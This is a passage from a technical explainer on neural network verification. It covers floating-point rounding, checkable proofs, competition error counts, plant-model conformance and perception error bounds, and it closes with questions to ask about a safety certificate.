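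One remedy is to fix the order of operations in the deployed program. Bound propagation with outward rounding is then sound if the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding rules. But many programs on graphics processors do not execute operations in a fixed order, and a change of hardware or library can invalidate the proof.

Jia and Rinard also suggest restricting the network to a grid of values. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. With a grid spacing of 0.01 and an error of at most 0.001, a computed value of 0.3207 must have an exact value of 0.32, so rounding to the grid removes the error. They warn against instead verifying a slightly larger disturbance than the one claimed, because the extra margin is not guaranteed to be large enough.

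A user can also verify the code that implements a network instead of the mathematical network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 tasks. In the basic set-up, CBMC gave 371 correct verdicts but also raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750 tasks. PeSCo reported ten unsafe programs as safe. These tools model the arithmetic in more detail, but they can't yet replace specialised verifiers.

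### Proofs that another program can check

LP solvers also use floating-point arithmetic, and they accept solutions that violate constraints by up to a small tolerance. A star-set verifier discards a star when the solver reports it empty. If the solver is wrong, the computed set is missing every output in that star.

A verifier can guard against this by recording why each answer is correct. In the absolute-value network from the first section, the relaxed outputs p and q satisfy p ≤ (x + 1)/2 and q ≤ (1 − x)/2. To show that p + q never exceeds 1.5, the verifier only has to record that these two constraints should be added. A separate checker adds them in exact fractions, gets p + q ≤ 1, and accepts the proof without solving an LP. If the verifier split the problem into cases, the checker also needs a record for each case and must confirm that the cases cover the whole input set.

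The checker can be much shorter than the verifier, so people can inspect it or even prove it correct. Ladner and colleagues cite three papers on verifiers that produce proofs for a checker, and want the annual competition to require such proofs eventually. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites a robustness certifier whose program has been formally proved correct. But a checked proof about real numbers doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network.

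### Wrong verdicts in the competition

The verification competition gives some idea of how often verifiers are wrong. Its reports count a verdict as incorrect if a tool calls a case safe when a valid counterexample exists, or claims a violation without supplying a valid counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues give two counts for 2025, one requiring a counterexample to violate the property exactly and one allowing a tolerance of one millionth.

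| Tool | 2025, exact check | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | did not enter | did not enter | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | did not enter | did not enter | 14 |
| ACT | did not enter | did not enter | 10 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 495 | 1,135 |

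Agate, an early version of a new tool, gave most of the wrong verdicts in 2026. Its developer found a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. The other twelve tools gave 180 wrong verdicts and about 24,100 correct ones, an error rate of 0.7%. Vibecheck, the verifier written with Claude Code, gave 3,108 correct verdicts and no wrong ones.

One wrong verdict cancels the points from 15 correct ones, so a few errors can wipe out much of a tool's score. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, nnenum got 841 cases right and 54 wrong, which left it with 310 points instead of 8,410. NeuralSAT got 963 right and 86 wrong, and finished with a negative score.

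The 2025 tolerance added 433 wrong verdicts, all in cases that tools had declared safe. Kaulen and colleagues introduced it because some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. But a tolerance also changes the property being checked. With a tolerance of one millionth, an output of 0.9999995 would count as a violation even if the network provably stays below the limit of 1.

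The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly in the permitted set, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed software version. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't penalise other tools that declared the case safe.

For most cases, the organisers don't know the right answer. They discover a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, so an error shared by every tool can go unnoticed. SobolBox judges safety from samples and an optimiser's search, and its developer acknowledges that its "safe" verdicts are not sound, but it still earned points for 204 of them in 2026. ACT declared all 200 cases of a vision benchmark safe, while α,β-CROWN declared 123 safe. Nobody found a counterexample, so all 200 counted as correct. ACT may have a method that suits these networks well, but we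 can't tell that from the score alone.

Two benchmarks address this problem. One consists of networks built from logic puzzles with known answers. The other, SoundnessBench, includes counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench, and the team's own tool gave one wrong verdict in 60 and lost to Vibecheck on that benchmark.

A user can apply similar checks to a single certificate, for example by running a second verifier that shares no code with the first. ACT also runs sampled inputs through the network and checks that its intermediate values stay within the computed bounds. A value clearly outside its bounds reveals an error in the verifier, even if the final verdict is right.

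### From the plant's equations to the vehicle

Tran and colleagues fitted the car model in their emergency braking proof to the CARLA simulator. They started the model and the simulator from the same state, compared plots of the runs, and concluded that the model captures the simulated car's behaviour very well. But they don't bound the difference between the two, and the proof treats the model as exact. A real car could also behave differently from both, for example because of worn brakes, a wet road or a delay in the braking system.

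Conformance testing turns this difference into part of the model. Engineers record the real system, compare each measured step with the model's prediction, and add a disturbance large enough to explain every recording. For the car's speed, the equation becomes

v′ = v + u/15 + w, where −W ≤ w ≤ W.

The verifier then has to prove safety for every sequence of disturbances within these limits. In a star set, each step adds a generator that changes the speed by W, multiplied by a new weight between −1 and 1. The disturbance also covers errors in the network that calculates the acceleration.

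Suppose the largest error in the recordings is 0.02 m/s per step. If every error is this large and in the same direction, and the policy doesn't respond to them, after 60 steps the speed is off by 1.2 m/s and the distance by about 2.4 metres. A policy that observes the true speed can correct some of this, so a closed-loop analysis may give a smaller error. A larger W makes the model more realistic but also widens the reachable sets, which can change the result from "proved" to "unknown".

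The reliability of the limit W depends on the recordings. If engineers record 99 runs and a future run comes from the same conditions, the chance that its largest error exceeds those of all the recorded runs is at most 1 in 100, by the same reasoning as conformal inference. This bound does not apply to an icy road if all the recordings come from dry ones.

Gupta and Hwang's analysis of learned plants and the runtime shield of Kochdumper and colleagues both include an error term of this kind, but the published braking and cruise control proofs do not.

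### When the policy has to rely on a camera

The braking proof also assumes that the measured distance is correct. In the plotted run, the car stopped only 1.88 metres from the obstacle. If the camera had overstated the distance by 2 metres throughout, the policy would have received the same readings with the car 2 metres closer to the obstacle, and the car would have hit it.

The simplest way to include perception is to put a bound on its error. The verifier gives the policy the true state plus an error, but applies the resulting action to the true state. Take the policy u = −0.5x and the plant x′ = x + u from the closed-loop section, and let the measurement be wrong by up to 0.1. The next state is

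x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.5e, where −0.1 ≤ e ≤ 0.1.

A state that starts between −1 and 1 is now guaranteed to be within about 0.101 of zero after ten steps, instead of 0.001, and further steps never bring this bound below 0.1. The loop remains stable but is less accurate. The same method works for a braking policy, but someone still has to show that the camera's error stays within the bound. The aircraft landing study proves part of such a claim by showing that small image changes don't move the detected runway points.

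Another approach is to model how the image is produced. In a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, a generator network takes a distance and a few noise variables and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance, which a second network then processes. A verifier can treat the two as a single network with only five inputs, although the image between them has thousands of values. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each decided 20 of the 21 cases, proving eight and finding violations in 12. In a similar benchmark, a generator shears images of handwritten digits. Six tools decided all 72 cases, proving 64 and finding violations in eight.

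These benchmarks check only the network's output, but a generator can also be included in the control loop. In 2021, Sydney Katz and colleagues at Stanford connected an image generator to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for every image the generator can produce. The proof doesn't cover real images that the generator can't produce, such as one with an unusual shadow.

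Sometimes a simpler image model is enough. The MetaRoom benchmark, for example, records the lowest and highest value of each pixel during a small camera movement, then lets every pixel vary independently within that range. The resulting set also contains many images that no camera position could produce, which makes a proof harder than necessary.

### Which images does a perception proof cover?

A requirement such as "never steer left when the road bends right" is easy to state in words, but nobody can write "the road bends right" as constraints on pixels. Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), let a second network learn this condition. They studied an Audi network that takes a camera image and outputs the next point for the car to drive to. Their method works as follows:

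1. People label training images according to whether the road bends right.
2. A small classifier learns to predict this label from the values in one of the last layers of the driving network.
3. The verifier searches for values in that layer that the classifier labels "bends right" and that also make the driving network steer left.
4. If it finds none, the network is safe for every image that the classifier recognises as a right-hand bend.

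The verifier analyses only the last few layers, which avoids the millions of neurons before them, but it needs limits on the values that enter those layers. Limits that cover every possible image are very wide and produce counterexamples that look like noise. Cheng and colleagues instead use the range seen in the training data, which comes from a section of the German A9 motorway. If a neuron's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6 in training, the proof assumes that they stay in this range. A monitor in the car checks this for every new image and raises a warning if a value falls outside its range.

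Separate ranges for each neuron were often too loose, so the researchers also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. With these limits, they proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left on a right-hand bend. They couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight ahead there, and they suspect this is because of a flaw in the network itself.

The classifier is the weak point of this method. If it fails to recognise a right-hand bend, the proof doesn't cover that image, so the guarantee depends on how often such misses occur. The method didn't work for some conditions. A classifier for detecting vehicles in the next lane did little better than chance, probably because the driving network discards this information before its last layers. The monitor doesn't reliably catch misclassified images, because their neuron values can still be ordinary.

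### Questions to ask about a certificate

- Which inputs or initial states does the proof cover, and how wide is that set in familiar units such as grey levels or metres?
- What exactly is the property, and would breaking it cause harm? If it concerns labels, are they the true labels or the network's own?
- How many seconds of operation does a closed-loop proof cover, and what keeps the system safe afterwards?
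- Does the guarantee hold for every input or only with some probability, and did any part of the set come back as "unknown"?
- Does the proof apply to the exact weights, number format and hardware in use, and has a second tool or an independent checker confirmed it?
- How much error does the proof allow in the plant model and the sensors, and which measurements support those limits?
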